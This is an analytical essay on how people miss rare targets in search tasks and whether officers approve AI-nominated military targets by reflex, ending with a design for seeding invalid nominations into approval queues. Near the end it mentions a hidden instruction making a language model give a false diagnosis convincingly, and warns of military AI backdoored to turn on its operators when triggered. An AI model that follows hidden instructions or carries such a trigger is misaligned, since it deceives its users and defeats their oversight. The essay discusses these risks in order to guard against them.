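In double reading, two volunteers searched every image. In the alternative, only one did, which halved the number of real images per person and made room for catch trials. Every catch trial contained a target, and volunteers got feedback on each one. These trials raised prevalence to 44%. Reviewers then checked what the single searcher had reported. The researchers assumed a hospital could not deceive its radiologists, so they told the volunteers that the extra targets were there to raise prevalence.

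When the target was a faint letter T, catch trials probably increased both hits and false alarms. Repeatedly resampling the data gave odds of about 9 to 1 that hits had increased, about 6 to 1 that false alarms had, and only about 3 to 1 that sensitivity had improved. In a second experiment, the target was a fuzzy disc that looked more like a tumour. Hits probably increased again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve.

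Such an increase would be a serious problem in a clinic. In 1,000 images at 4% prevalence, it would produce about 125 additional false alarms. Even if the catch trials had turned every miss into a hit, they would have added at least three false alarms for each additional tumour found. At a prevalence of 0.5%, which is more typical of cancer screening, they would have added at least 25. The researchers decided against recommending a clinical trial.

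Their study compared one searcher with seeds against two searchers, not against one working without help, so it does not show that seeding is useless. With only seven pairs of searchers, it could also have missed a modest difference in sensitivity. Some false alarms may have come from the checking procedure, which accepted a single searcher's report if either of two reviewers agreed with it. Still, the study is a better guide to difficult searches than the experiments with letters, and it suggests that heavy seeding mostly makes people report more, including things that aren't there.

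### Evidence from airports

Becker and colleagues cite a chapter by Catchpole and colleagues as evidence that threat detection increased at airports that adopted TIP, compared with airports that did not. Screeners also said that TIP made the job more engaging, which led to speculation that it helped them stay vigilant. Becker and colleagues cite a 2009 conference paper by Cutler and Paddock for the idea that TIP might directly improve the detection of rare threats. They cite both works, among others, as suggesting that the benefit may depend on the picture library, when and how often items appear, and the feedback about missed threats.

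The summary by Becker and colleagues gives no figures and does not explain how the airports measured detection. If the airports used fictional items, the comparison is circular, since screeners who see such items every day should get better at finding them. Airports that adopt a new system early may also have better training or management than other airports. The comparison is encouraging, but it can't show that TIP caused screeners to find more real weapons.

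American records are unlikely to show whether inserted targets help people find real ones, because they cover only fictional threats. They also have gaps, which GAO's *Aviation Security* charts for 2009 to 2014.

A better test would randomly assign checkpoints different insertion rates, including zero, and compare the results of covert tests. Suppose screeners find 79% of hidden items without TIP, which was the average pass rate in the European study by Buser and colleagues, and 84% with it. An airport would need about 940 covert tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Buser and colleagues had fewer than 1,200 in total. Detecting a smaller benefit, which seems at least as likely, would take many more.

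### Why feedback can help or hurt

Bursts of targets with feedback reduce the low-prevalence effect, but in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback on every trial made the effect larger. These findings are compatible because the two kinds of feedback give people different impressions of how common targets are.

If two of 100 images contain a weapon, a person who gets feedback on every image will learn 98 times that there was nothing to find. In the scattered version of the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, students got feedback only on the seeds, so all 50 messages were about images that contained a target. During the 2007 bursts, half of the images with feedback contained a weapon. Caruso and colleagues argue that people use the trials with feedback to estimate how common targets are across all trials, so feedback on every trial confirms that targets are rare, while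 feedback on seeds alone makes them seem common.

Other experiments fit this explanation. Caruso and colleagues describe a comparison of two very similar studies by Wolfe's group, from 2007 and 2009, in which the low-prevalence effect was larger with feedback on every trial. They also cite work by Papesh and others on matching unfamiliar faces, where the effect appeared only when people got feedback. In both cases, people who got feedback could learn the true prevalence from it.

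TIP gives selective feedback too, because screeners get a message after every fictional item but not after clearing a harmless bag. Bag searches counteract this, because they show screeners that most of their alarms on ordinary bags were false. That feedback probably discourages false alarms, but it may also remind screeners how rare real threats are.

A screener could also learn that fictional threats are fairly common and real ones very rare. This does little harm if the two look alike, because the screener cannot search for one and ignore the other. But if the fictional threats look artificial, the screener can become more willing to report them while remaining as reluctant as before to report anything else. Realistic images therefore matter for improving performance as well as measuring it.

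### Other remedies

Telling people that they miss more targets than they really do is another way to make them think targets are common. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tested this on 60 people without medical training, who searched mammograms for cancers at 4% prevalence. After each block, a third of them read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%, regardless of their real score.

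People whose feedback exaggerated their misses missed fewer cancers than a group that got no feedback, but they also gave more false alarms, and their sensitivity did not change reliably. Kunar and colleagues then exaggerated both misses and false alarms in another group's feedback, hoping to reduce both. False alarms still rose, and misses no longer fell reliably. An employer who used exaggerated feedback would have to keep lying to staff, who could discover it by comparing their scores.

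Honest appeals had mixed results. People who signed a pledge to do their best missed fewer targets in a letter search, but not in a mammogram task. Reading an emotive passage about the importance of finding cancers reduced misses on the mammogram task without a detectable rise in false alarms. It is too early to rely on such messages, because each group had only 20 people and the warning that Kosovicheva and colleagues gave drivers about rare hazards had no significant effect.

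In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues (2022) asked people to pick the object most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the target was present. They found no sign of the low-prevalence effect in three laboratory experiments with about 40 people each. But screeners using this strategy would pick an object in every bag, so they would still have to decide which bags to search.

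Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to solve this problem in 2025 by adding a second question. People first picked the object most similar to a target, then decided whether it really was one. According to Becker and colleagues, the low-prevalence effect came back in the second answer. Even when people have to choose a suspicious object, they evidently still tend to dismiss it when targets are rare.

Rewards can make people value rare targets more. In each experiment in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi and colleagues had 36 people look for three possible targets that differed in prevalence. When the rarer targets earned more points towards a lottery, people found them faster and missed fewer than when all targets earned the same. Prevalence still influenced performance more than the rewards did. One earlier study found that higher rewards restored the detection of rare targets,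 but two others contradicted it.

Paying screeners for finding real bombs would be pointless, since most will never see one. An employer offering rewards would have to pay mainly for finding seeded items, so rewards would supplement seeding more than replace it. Rewards would also encourage false alarms unless screeners were penalized for them.

Adding a second reader helps most when the two people miss different things. If each misses a share m of the targets, and their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

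m² + r·m(1 − m)

Two people who each miss 30% of targets would together miss 9% if their misses were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, they would miss 19.5%, and with a correlation of 1, the second person would catch nothing the first had missed. In the 2007 experiments by Wolfe's group, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Kunar and others later found that double reading did reduce misses in a simulated mammogram task. The benefit may depend on the images, and double reading always takes a second person's time.

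Menneer and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets when each searcher looked for a different type than when one person looked for all of them. Dividing the targets this way could make two people's efforts less redundant, although neither would then check the other's work. An organisation that already uses two readers could also show both the same seeded items. The share that both miss would show how much protection the second reader adds. The organisation could hardly learn this from real targets, because those that both readers miss go unreported.

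## Whether people approve machine-nominated targets by reflex

Planting invalid nominations in a queue is worthwhile only if approvers overlook faults they could have noticed. The best-known sign that they do is an Israeli officer's statement that he spent 20 seconds on each target in Gaza. Experiments with military personnel suggest otherwise. In the largest, people were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from a machine than from human officers.

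Automation bias means following a machine's output when the available evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting or discounting output that one should have followed. Reflexive approval can look like automation bias, but an officer who signs everything unread would also approve a human analyst's nominations without reading them.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

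The figure comes from *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham about Lavender, software that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

The 20-second figure first appears near the top of the article, beside a general remark that human staff often served as a "rubber stamp", and Longreads (2024) quoted this passage when the article came out. Further down, the article attributes the figure to one senior officer, B., who was describing a single step. He checked that the target was a man, which he could tell from a voice. The army assumed that Lavender had made a mistake if it marked a woman, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. did dozens of these checks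 a day and felt that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The expected harm to civilians still had to be examined afterwards.

B. could have spent far longer on each target unless other duties filled his day, since fifty targets at 20 seconds each take less than 17 minutes. According to the officers, the checks were short because the army had decided that more checking was unnecessary. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it was right about their links to Hamas 90% of the time. The army then gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists, and officers essentially had to treat them as orders.

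B. was doing the job as the army had defined it, unlike a screener who daydreams while bags go by. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) draws the same distinction, placing the fault with the organisation rather than the operator's psychology when standard procedures call for more trust in software than its accuracy warrants. B. would have missed a seeded nomination with the wrong address, but the army would have learned only that he followed instructions.

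But he also described something closer to reflex. He said officers checked Lavender's output more thoroughly at first and stopped doing so once it seemed to be right most of the time. People may well do this without being ordered to, and an army may then turn the habit into a rule.

If one in ten of the 37,000 people was wrongly marked, about 3,700 were. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. The error rate may also have been higher at times. B. said that the army attacked people with lower ratings on days when targets ran short, and that a looser definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. He said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else. Checking for a male voice would rarely catch these mistakes.

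The Israeli military rejects this account. It told +972 and Local Call that its software only assists officers and that an analyst must examine every target independently. In a reply to the Guardian, it denied using any artificial intelligence that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its procedures require an assessment of civilian harm for each target.

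Most of this reply concerns what the rules require, so it does not establish how long analysts actually spent on a target. The denial that any software makes predictions is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham describes. In it, the head of an Israeli military AI centre explained how a system had found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. But he was describing a 2021 operation, so the lecture does not show what the army used in 2023.

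Independent confirmation is scarce. The Guardian published its own report, but Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post article from December 2024, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. Both accounts could be true, because a commander who is satisfied with 90% accuracy may well decide a few seconds of checking is enough.

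The officers' testimony is good evidence that some approvals involved hardly any examination. It can't show how common such approvals were, or how many mistakes a closer look would have prevented.

Examining each person more closely would have required a lot of staff. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) argues that tools like Lavender might be a useful start if the army had enough analysts to investigate every person and place they recommend. Spending an hour on each of 37,000 people would occupy 100 analysts for 37 ten-hour days, while a single officer spending 20 seconds on each could finish the list in three weeks.

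### The war against Iran

Public accounts of the 2026 war against Iran contain much less about the people who approved targets. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a March 2026 Bloomberg article, write that US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps identify targets. Information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, mentions reports that such systems were central to both American and Israeli operations.

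Neither work reports how long approvers spent on each nomination, what share they refused or how many invalid ones they approved. Targeting in the Iran war was fast, but its error rate is still unknown, so the war can't yet be cited as a demonstrated case of reflexive approval.

Bloomberg reported in 2024, according to The Conversation's *Gaza war*, that an operator could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Kahn and colleagues describe a US Army corps in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had during the Iraq war. Some of the people no longer needed may have been catching mistakes, in which case more invalid nominations would reach the person who approves them.

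The number of strikes can rise without approvals getting worse. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who find 100 legitimate targets in a year and software that finds 50 a day, about 180 times as many. Even if officers examined each target carefully and approved only lawful attacks, the destruction could be enormous. Shereshevsky considers this a more profound risk than automation bias, and seeded nominations would not reduce it.

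### What speed and approval rates leave out

A 98.6% approval rate doesn't prove that an officer approves nominations by reflex, because the officer may have had few reasons to refuse. The table compares a careful officer, who catches 80% of invalid nominations, with a careless one, who catches 5%. Both wrongly reject 1% of valid nominations.

| Officer | Share of nominations that are invalid | Approval rate | Invalid nominations approved, per 10,000 reviewed |
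|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 91.1% | 200 |
| Careless | 10% | 98.6% | 950 |
| Careful | 0.5% | 98.6% | 10 |
| Careless | 0.5% | 99.0% | 48 |

The careless officer in the second row and the careful one in the third have the same approval rate, but the careless officer lets through 95 times as many invalid nominations. To tell them apart, the investigator would need to know how many nominations were invalid, which nobody knows when errors go unnoticed.

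High approval rates are even more likely when analysts have already screened the nominations. If 10% of the software's nominations are invalid and analysts remove nine out of ten of those, only about 1.1% of the nominations that reach the approving officer are invalid. Even a perfect officer would then approve almost 99%. Much of the disagreement about Gaza is about whether analysts did this earlier screening. The IDF maintains that analysts verified every target, whereas Abraham's sources said that for junior militants, the check for a male voice was the only one before the question of civilian harm.

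A short decision time is also ambiguous evidence of reflexive approval, since airport screeners find most hidden items in a few seconds per image. A commander who has followed a target for a week may need only a moment to confirm the final file.

An investigator who knows what there was to read can use the approval time to rule out careful reading. A file of 600 words takes about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so an officer who approves it in 20 seconds has not read it all. But the officer may have read the one paragraph they had to check. To judge the decision, the investigator also needs to know the officer's duties and what colleagues had already verified.

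Approving nearly everything can also be a deliberate choice. One of Abraham's sources defended the minimal checks by arguing that a junior militant wasn't worth an officer's time and that the army was willing to accept the errors. The earlier formula for the best criterion shows that this argument depends on how much worse a wrongful attack is than a wrongful refusal. In a queue where 10% of nominations are invalid and the files are so thin that they hardly separate valid from invalid ones (a d′ of 0.5), the best c is about 4.4 if the two errors are equally bad, and the officer should reject practically nothing. If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad, the best c is zero, and the officer should reject about 60% of the invalid nominations and about 40% of the valid ones.

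A reviewer who thinks a wrongful attack on a family home is no worse than a missed chance to attack a junior militant can approve the whole list while paying full attention. Few people would accept that view, but more vigilance would not change the mind of a reviewer who does. That would take a different rule or more evidence in the file.

### Experiments with cadets and serving personnel

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in the comparison group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

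Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips, and its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. They gave a first answer, then usually received advice from what they believed was an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice came with a note describing its source as extensively tested or still in training. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

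The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see everything they needed to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with advice from an algorithm | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on its advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when its advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

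The last row is the most direct measure of automation bias because it covers only cases where the advice was wrong. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the 95% confidence intervals (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public) don't overlap.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but the cadets may also have been better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to an algorithm's. The difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

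The third row of the table probably isn't strong evidence of algorithm aversion, though Kahn and colleagues interpret it that way. About half of the advice was right, so the cadets received correct advice from the algorithm in roughly 258 trials. If all 229 cases counted as rejections, the cadets would have rejected nearly 90% of that correct advice. The counts make more sense if most of these cadets had been right from the start and had no reason to switch. The true rate of aversion must be lower, but the published totals aren't enough to calculate it.

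The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source had supposedly been tested extensively, but whether the source was human or a machine made little difference. This finding may matter more for an approval queue than the comparison with the public. An officer who trusts a machine because of its good record would probably also trust a human analyst with a similar record, so replacing the software with people would not necessarily remove the problem.

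Another experiment with future officers found no sign that they deferred to software. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play the gunner of a remote weapon in 2024, with funding from the Australian Army. In each of 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger approached friendly soldiers and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and the labels could be right or wrong. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the correct decision.

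Correct labels did not detectably help participants, even though their own judgement left much room for improvement. If the published model for one series is an ordinary logistic regression, then in the sharper clips they made the correct decision about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera. They evidently shot many people who posed no threat.

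Dobos and colleagues warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, so the trainees may have ignored them. The trainees could also see the scene themselves, whereas an approving officer depends on what others have put in a file. The experiment used so few people and clips that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The largest study is *Black Box Warfare*, which Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system to make decisions about strikes. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high.

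Shereshevsky writes in an essay about the study that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. More detailed information removed the gap. He and his co-authors found no evidence of automation bias, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This study is the best evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically obey a targeting machine, because the participants were military personnel and the system resembled a real one. But their lower willingness to approve shows a stricter criterion for approval, which does not establish that they could tell valid nominations from invalid ones. They could have refused more of both. The effect of extra detail is ambiguous for the same reason. The abstract describes it as more thoughtful evaluation, but an explanation can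 also make a bad nomination more convincing.

The participants also knew that nobody would die. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. It is easier to be cautious in a survey, where no commander is shouting for more targets, as B. said his superiors did.

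Aversion to software can also cause harm. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output. An officer who distrusts software may reject a wrongful attack that it recommends, but may also approve one that it recommends against.

### From searching pictures to judging files

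None of these experiments tested what happens when errors are rare. The cadets judged ten aircraft, and about half of the advice they received was wrong. The Australian trainees saw 12 clips, and wrong labels were one of only three conditions. Neither study used a long queue with an occasional error, and the Israeli experiments compared sources of intelligence rather than rare and common errors. The results are therefore not evidence against a low-prevalence effect at the two-hundredth nomination of a long shift.

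A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, gives some reason to expect the effect. It found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was constantly very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Very accurate software produces few errors for people to catch, so this resembles the low-prevalence effect. The match isn't exact, because the software differed in how steady its accuracy was as well as in how often it failed. The finding also fits B.'s account of officers who checked less once the machine had proved reliable.

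The West Point design may also understate this problem. Cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an approving officer sees the machine's conclusion first and then looks for a reason to disagree. Forming an independent view first is probably good protection, but an ordinary approval queue does not require it.

Whether the low-prevalence effect carries over to target approval depends on why people miss rare items in a search. One cause, stopping the search too soon, seems likely to carry over, because an officer also has to decide when to stop reading and, after hundreds of valid nominations, may come to believe that the last few pages never matter.

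The shift to a stricter criterion is less certain to carry over, because it is often smaller without feedback and prevalence-induced concept change can even reverse it. Feedback in targeting seems to be poor. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes no indication of any process for correcting Lavender while it was in use. If engineers are not told about mistakes, approving officers probably are not told either.

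Wrongly approving a target also differs morally from wrongly answering "absent", because the officer has authorised an attack while the screener has failed to act. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful actions more severely than equally harmful inaction. This should make officers more reluctant to approve a target than screeners are to clear a bag, which fits the Israeli result. An organisation can reverse this reluctance by letting officers approve with one click but asking them to justify refusals in writing.

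More careful reading would not catch every invalid nomination, because the file may not contain the reason to refuse. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes an Israeli map that divided Gaza into 620 sections, each coloured according to how many residents had left, based on tracking more than a million mobile phones. Such a map cannot show whether a particular family stayed behind.

Officers probably read less thoroughly when invalid nominations are rare, at least when the files are long and the software has a good record. It is much less clear whether they also demand stronger evidence before refusing a nomination. The visual search figure of about 20 additional misses per 100 targets should not be applied to these officers, because those tasks involved different materials, stakes and feedback.

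Researchers could run a direct test by giving two groups of officers the same invalid files and comparing the miss rates. One group would see the files in a queue where 2% of nominations are invalid, and the other in a queue where half are. If fifty officers each reviewed 200 files in the 2% queue, they would make 200 decisions about invalid nominations in total, enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points. Each officer would need ten hours at three minutes per file, whereas the cadets at West Point spent about 12 minutes on their survey.

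## How invalid nominations could be seeded into a weapon approval queue

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a military planted invalid nominations in a working approval queue, or even a detailed proposal for one. The closest published idea is the reliance drill, a test for people who take advice from AI, and its inventors rule out live drills for military command. Any design for an approval queue would also have to solve a problem that airports don't have, because an officer who approves a seeded nomination has authorised an attack, whereas a screener who misses a fictional bomb lets through a harmless bag.

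### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an organisation secretly put mistakes into the AI advice its staff receive. Staff who notice and reject the mistakes pass the drill. The organisation flags those who accept them as possibly over-reliant, meaning that they follow AI advice on problems they would have solved better on their own. The drill therefore cannot measure someone's reliance using a mistake they could not have found unaided. Hunter and colleagues compare the drills to phishing simulations, in which a company sends its employees fake scam emails to see who falls for them.

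Hunter and colleagues' main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft emails to patients. The system would insert a small but important medical error into about one email in a thousand. The software could prevent doctors from sending anything during a drill, and doctors could suspend drills when a reply was urgent. In an earlier version of the paper, they also suggest immediately alerting any doctor who tries to send an email containing the error.

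After a drill, investigators would check for harm and debrief the doctor, partly to keep the doctor from distrusting good advice. Anyone who failed would first get a warning, and people who kept failing would take a course on techniques such as checklists. If many failed, the organisation would change its procedures or, in an extreme case, stop using the AI. Hunter and colleagues present no results, but they outline a randomised trial with about 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance.

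They advise organisations to be more cautious about drills when decisions are urgent or irreversible, or safeguards are few. They consider the danger of misleading people during real nuclear command and control work too high in all cases. An appendix extends this rule to military operators who use AI to detect and respond to hostile activity. Their drills "must not be conducted in a real-world setting" and belong in a dedicated training environment, where long sessions could reproduce the sustained vigilance of real work. The same reasoning surely applies to an officer who approves attacks, since an attack can't be undone.

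### What others propose to test

The military has a longer history with inserted signals than with inserted nominations. In *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection*, Mackie, Wylie and Smith ran four experiments on whether injected signals and feedback helped sonar operators detect targets sooner. Like approving officers, sonar operators rarely encounter what they are looking for and usually get no feedback. But an officer who misses an inserted nomination could set off an attack, which isn't a risk when a sonar operator misses an injected signal.

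Recent proposals for military AI mostly concern tests before deployment or tests of the software. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) want states to test the whole targeting system, including the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work, in realistic conditions before using it. The U.S. Senate's *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that has not become law, would require the Secretary of Defense to assess how AI affects the skills of military personnel. The assessment would cover over-reliance, and the research could include controlled experiments or realistic simulations with and without AI.

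Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes pass/fail tests of whether targeting algorithms avoid recommending strikes where protected emblems, such as a red cross, are present. An article in Small Wars Journal proposes red teams that would attack a model to find its weaknesses and have the authority to block its deployment. Software could pass all of these tests even if the officer reviewing its output approved everything without reading it.

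Other proposals address the human decision-maker. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for a law that would, with some exceptions, give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but not to read a file. For civilian uses of AI, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed with the machine's output.

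Auditing real approvals is safer than seeding because it needs no false nominations, but it finds mistakes slowly. If 0.5% of nominations are invalid and an officer approves half of those, about one approval in 400 is wrong. Auditors would have to re-examine about 8,000 approvals to find 20 mistakes, and they might miss some. Seeding 20 invalid nominations gives 20 decisions with a known right answer.

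### Five kinds of invalid nomination

A useful set of seeds would cover the checks an officer has to make. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides the legal duty to verify a target into four steps: the attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides whether the person or object is a lawful target, and confirms that this is the person or object the weapon will hit. The examples in the table are invented.

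| Kind of seed | What the officer could notice | Check it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identity | The phone belongs to a militant, but recent photographs show his teenage son carrying it | Whether this is the intended person |
| Outdated intelligence | The summary calls the location confirmed, but the last sighting was 40 days ago | Whether the information is still reliable |
| Protected site | The image shows a red cross on the roof | Whether the law allows an attack |
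| Breach of the rules of engagement | Expected civilian harm exceeds what this officer may authorise | Whether the attack is within orders |
| Contradictory evidence | The file describes a missile launcher, but its measurements match a bus | Whether the evidence supports the recommendation |

A seed could also lack a source that the rules require, to test whether the officer asks for it. The fault's location should vary between files, so that officers don't learn to check only one page.

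Invalid nominations can be modeled on real mistakes. Israeli forces struck a visibly marked World Central Kitchen convoy in 2024, and Lawfare describes a crew that shot down a passenger plane after mistaking it for a fighter jet, which is only half the size. Other cases need more adaptation. According to Just Security, the US military mistook water jugs for explosives before its 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed an aid worker and nine other civilians. Reviewers may not be able to tell from an image what closed containers hold, so a fair seed based on this case would need another reason for doubt, such as children near the car.

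Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that officers who receive finished target profiles lack the context to judge whether an attack is lawful. If she is right, it may be impossible to write fair seeds for some queues, because an officer who sees only a name, a location and a score cannot discover that the man has stopped fighting, however carefully they check.

A military could check this before testing anybody by showing each seed to ten experienced officers, with plenty of time and no machine recommendation, and keeping the seed only if at least nine find the intended fault. A seed that 95% of careful officers would catch passes about 91% of the time, while one that only 70% would catch passes about 15% of the time. If few seeds pass, the files contain too little information, and making officers more attentive would not help much.

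The seeds must also be clearly invalid under the force's own rules, because countries require different levels of certainty before an attack. Sari reports that Norway's manual requires that a target be more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. If the evidence in a file suggests a 60% chance that a man is a fighter, the nomination might be acceptable under the Norwegian standard but not under the French one. Using that file as a seed would mostly test which standard the officer had in mind.

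Seeds also can't reveal what is missing from the queue. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow the options long before a commander realises there was a choice. An officer might reject every invalid nomination and never learn that the software had left out a less harmful alternative.

### Keeping a false nomination under control

Designers must next decide where the seed enters the process. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, as Sari describes it, staff develop and validate candidate targets before putting some forward for the commander's approval. A seed added at the start would waste the time of everyone who handled it along the way, and some of them might copy it into other records. It would be safer to add it at the end, on the screen of the officer being tested, with a fictional history of earlier checks.

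Few people would need to know which nominations were false. The commander would authorise the tests, a small team would prepare them, and two controllers on each shift could stop a test. With two controllers, an illness or a dead telephone would not leave the test unsupervised. Officers would know that tests took place, but not when. The safeguards against firing on a false nomination should not rely on the people who fire the weapons, because they might fail to recognise it.

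The team writing the seeds would need to know about protected sites and civilian life in the area. In the US, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would be an obvious source of help, but Shoker and Dorsey report that its staff fell from about 40 to 9 during 2025.

Seeds should stay in a separate store, and the approval software should display them without writing them to any intelligence database. An officer might still copy a seed's location into a message, request a drone flight or ask an analyst for more information. The software could end the test and reveal that the nomination was a seed whenever somebody tried to export, forward or act on it. It could not intercept a telephone call or a face-to-face conversation, so the controllers would have to monitor those. A separate permanent log would let investigators distinguish test approvals from real ones. Developers would also have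 to exclude officers' answers to seeds from any data used to train the targeting system.

Hunter and colleagues suggest that a language model can produce mistakes automatically, and they show a hidden instruction making one give a false diagnosis with a convincing explanation. This would be a dangerous way to make seeds for a weapon queue, because the live system would then contain an instruction to deceive its users. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that somebody could tamper with military AI so that it behaves normally until a trigger makes it act against its operators. It would be better for people to write the seeds outside the live system. The channel that delivers them would also need strong protection, because an enemy with access could insert false nominations.

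The most important protection prevents a weapon's release after somebody approves a seed. A weak version would treat the seed as an ordinary nomination and rely on a label to stop it, so losing the label could cause an attack. In a stronger version, only real nominations would get a release code, and weapons would not accept a target without one, so a seed would stay blocked even if the test software crashed.

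Even a reliable block can fail if it has to work often enough. With n seeds a year, a share m that officers approve, and a probability q that the block fails on an approved seed, the expected number of accidental releases is

n × m × q

Shoker and Dorsey write that the US credits AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. Adding 20 seeds a day to a queue of that size would mean 7,300 a year. If officers approved 30% of them and the block failed once in 10,000 approvals, the expected number of accidental releases would be about 0.22 a year, or about a 20% chance of at least one.

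A second, equally reliable and completely independent block would reduce the expected number of accidental releases to about 0.00002 a year. But the two blocks would probably share some software, power supplies or maintenance staff. If 1% of the failures in one block also disabled the other, the expected number would be about 0.002 a year, or one accidental release in roughly 450 years. These failure rates are all assumptions, but the formula does show a problem with live seeding, because the block has to work most often where officers approve most carelessly.

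Officers should learn that a nomination was a test as soon as they answer. An officer who approved a seed would otherwise believe they had ordered an attack, perhaps on a family, and might tell others about it. Officers who reject a nomination should also be told immediately whether it was a test, or they might assume that every strange nomination was one and stop reporting real errors. If the rejected nomination was real, an analyst should investigate the fault, since the software may be making the same mistake elsewhere. A fuller debriefing can wait until the end of the shift.

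### Real or harmless coordinates

A believable nomination needs a location that the officer can check on a map and in recent images. If the seed shows a real school, every check gives a consistent result, but the weapon hits the school if the block fails. If the seed gives coordinates in the open sea, a failed block probably harms nobody, but an officer who opens the map will see that something is wrong and reject the nomination because of its location. Nobody will then learn whether the officer would have noticed the intended fault.

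The software could show the real coordinates on the screen while keeping harmless ones, or none, in the record that goes to the weapon. This works only if nobody reads the coordinates from the screen and passes them on by radio. Designers could instead invent a place and create images of it, but its coordinates would still lie somewhere on Earth, and the images may contain clues that they are artificial, as airport TIP images do.

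A third option is similar to the airport method for cabin baggage, in which the software adds a fictional item to the image of a real bag. The test team could take a real nomination that another officer had already verified and approved, then add a fault to the copy that the tested officer sees, such as changing the date of the last sighting from yesterday to six weeks ago. If the block failed, the weapon would hit a target that somebody had properly checked.

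This makes a failure less harmful but still dangerous, because the target may have moved since the other officer approved it, or civilians may have arrived. If the false date leaked, colleagues might abandon a lawful attack. The method is also hard to use for protected sites, because adding a fictional school to a real military base would require convincing images.

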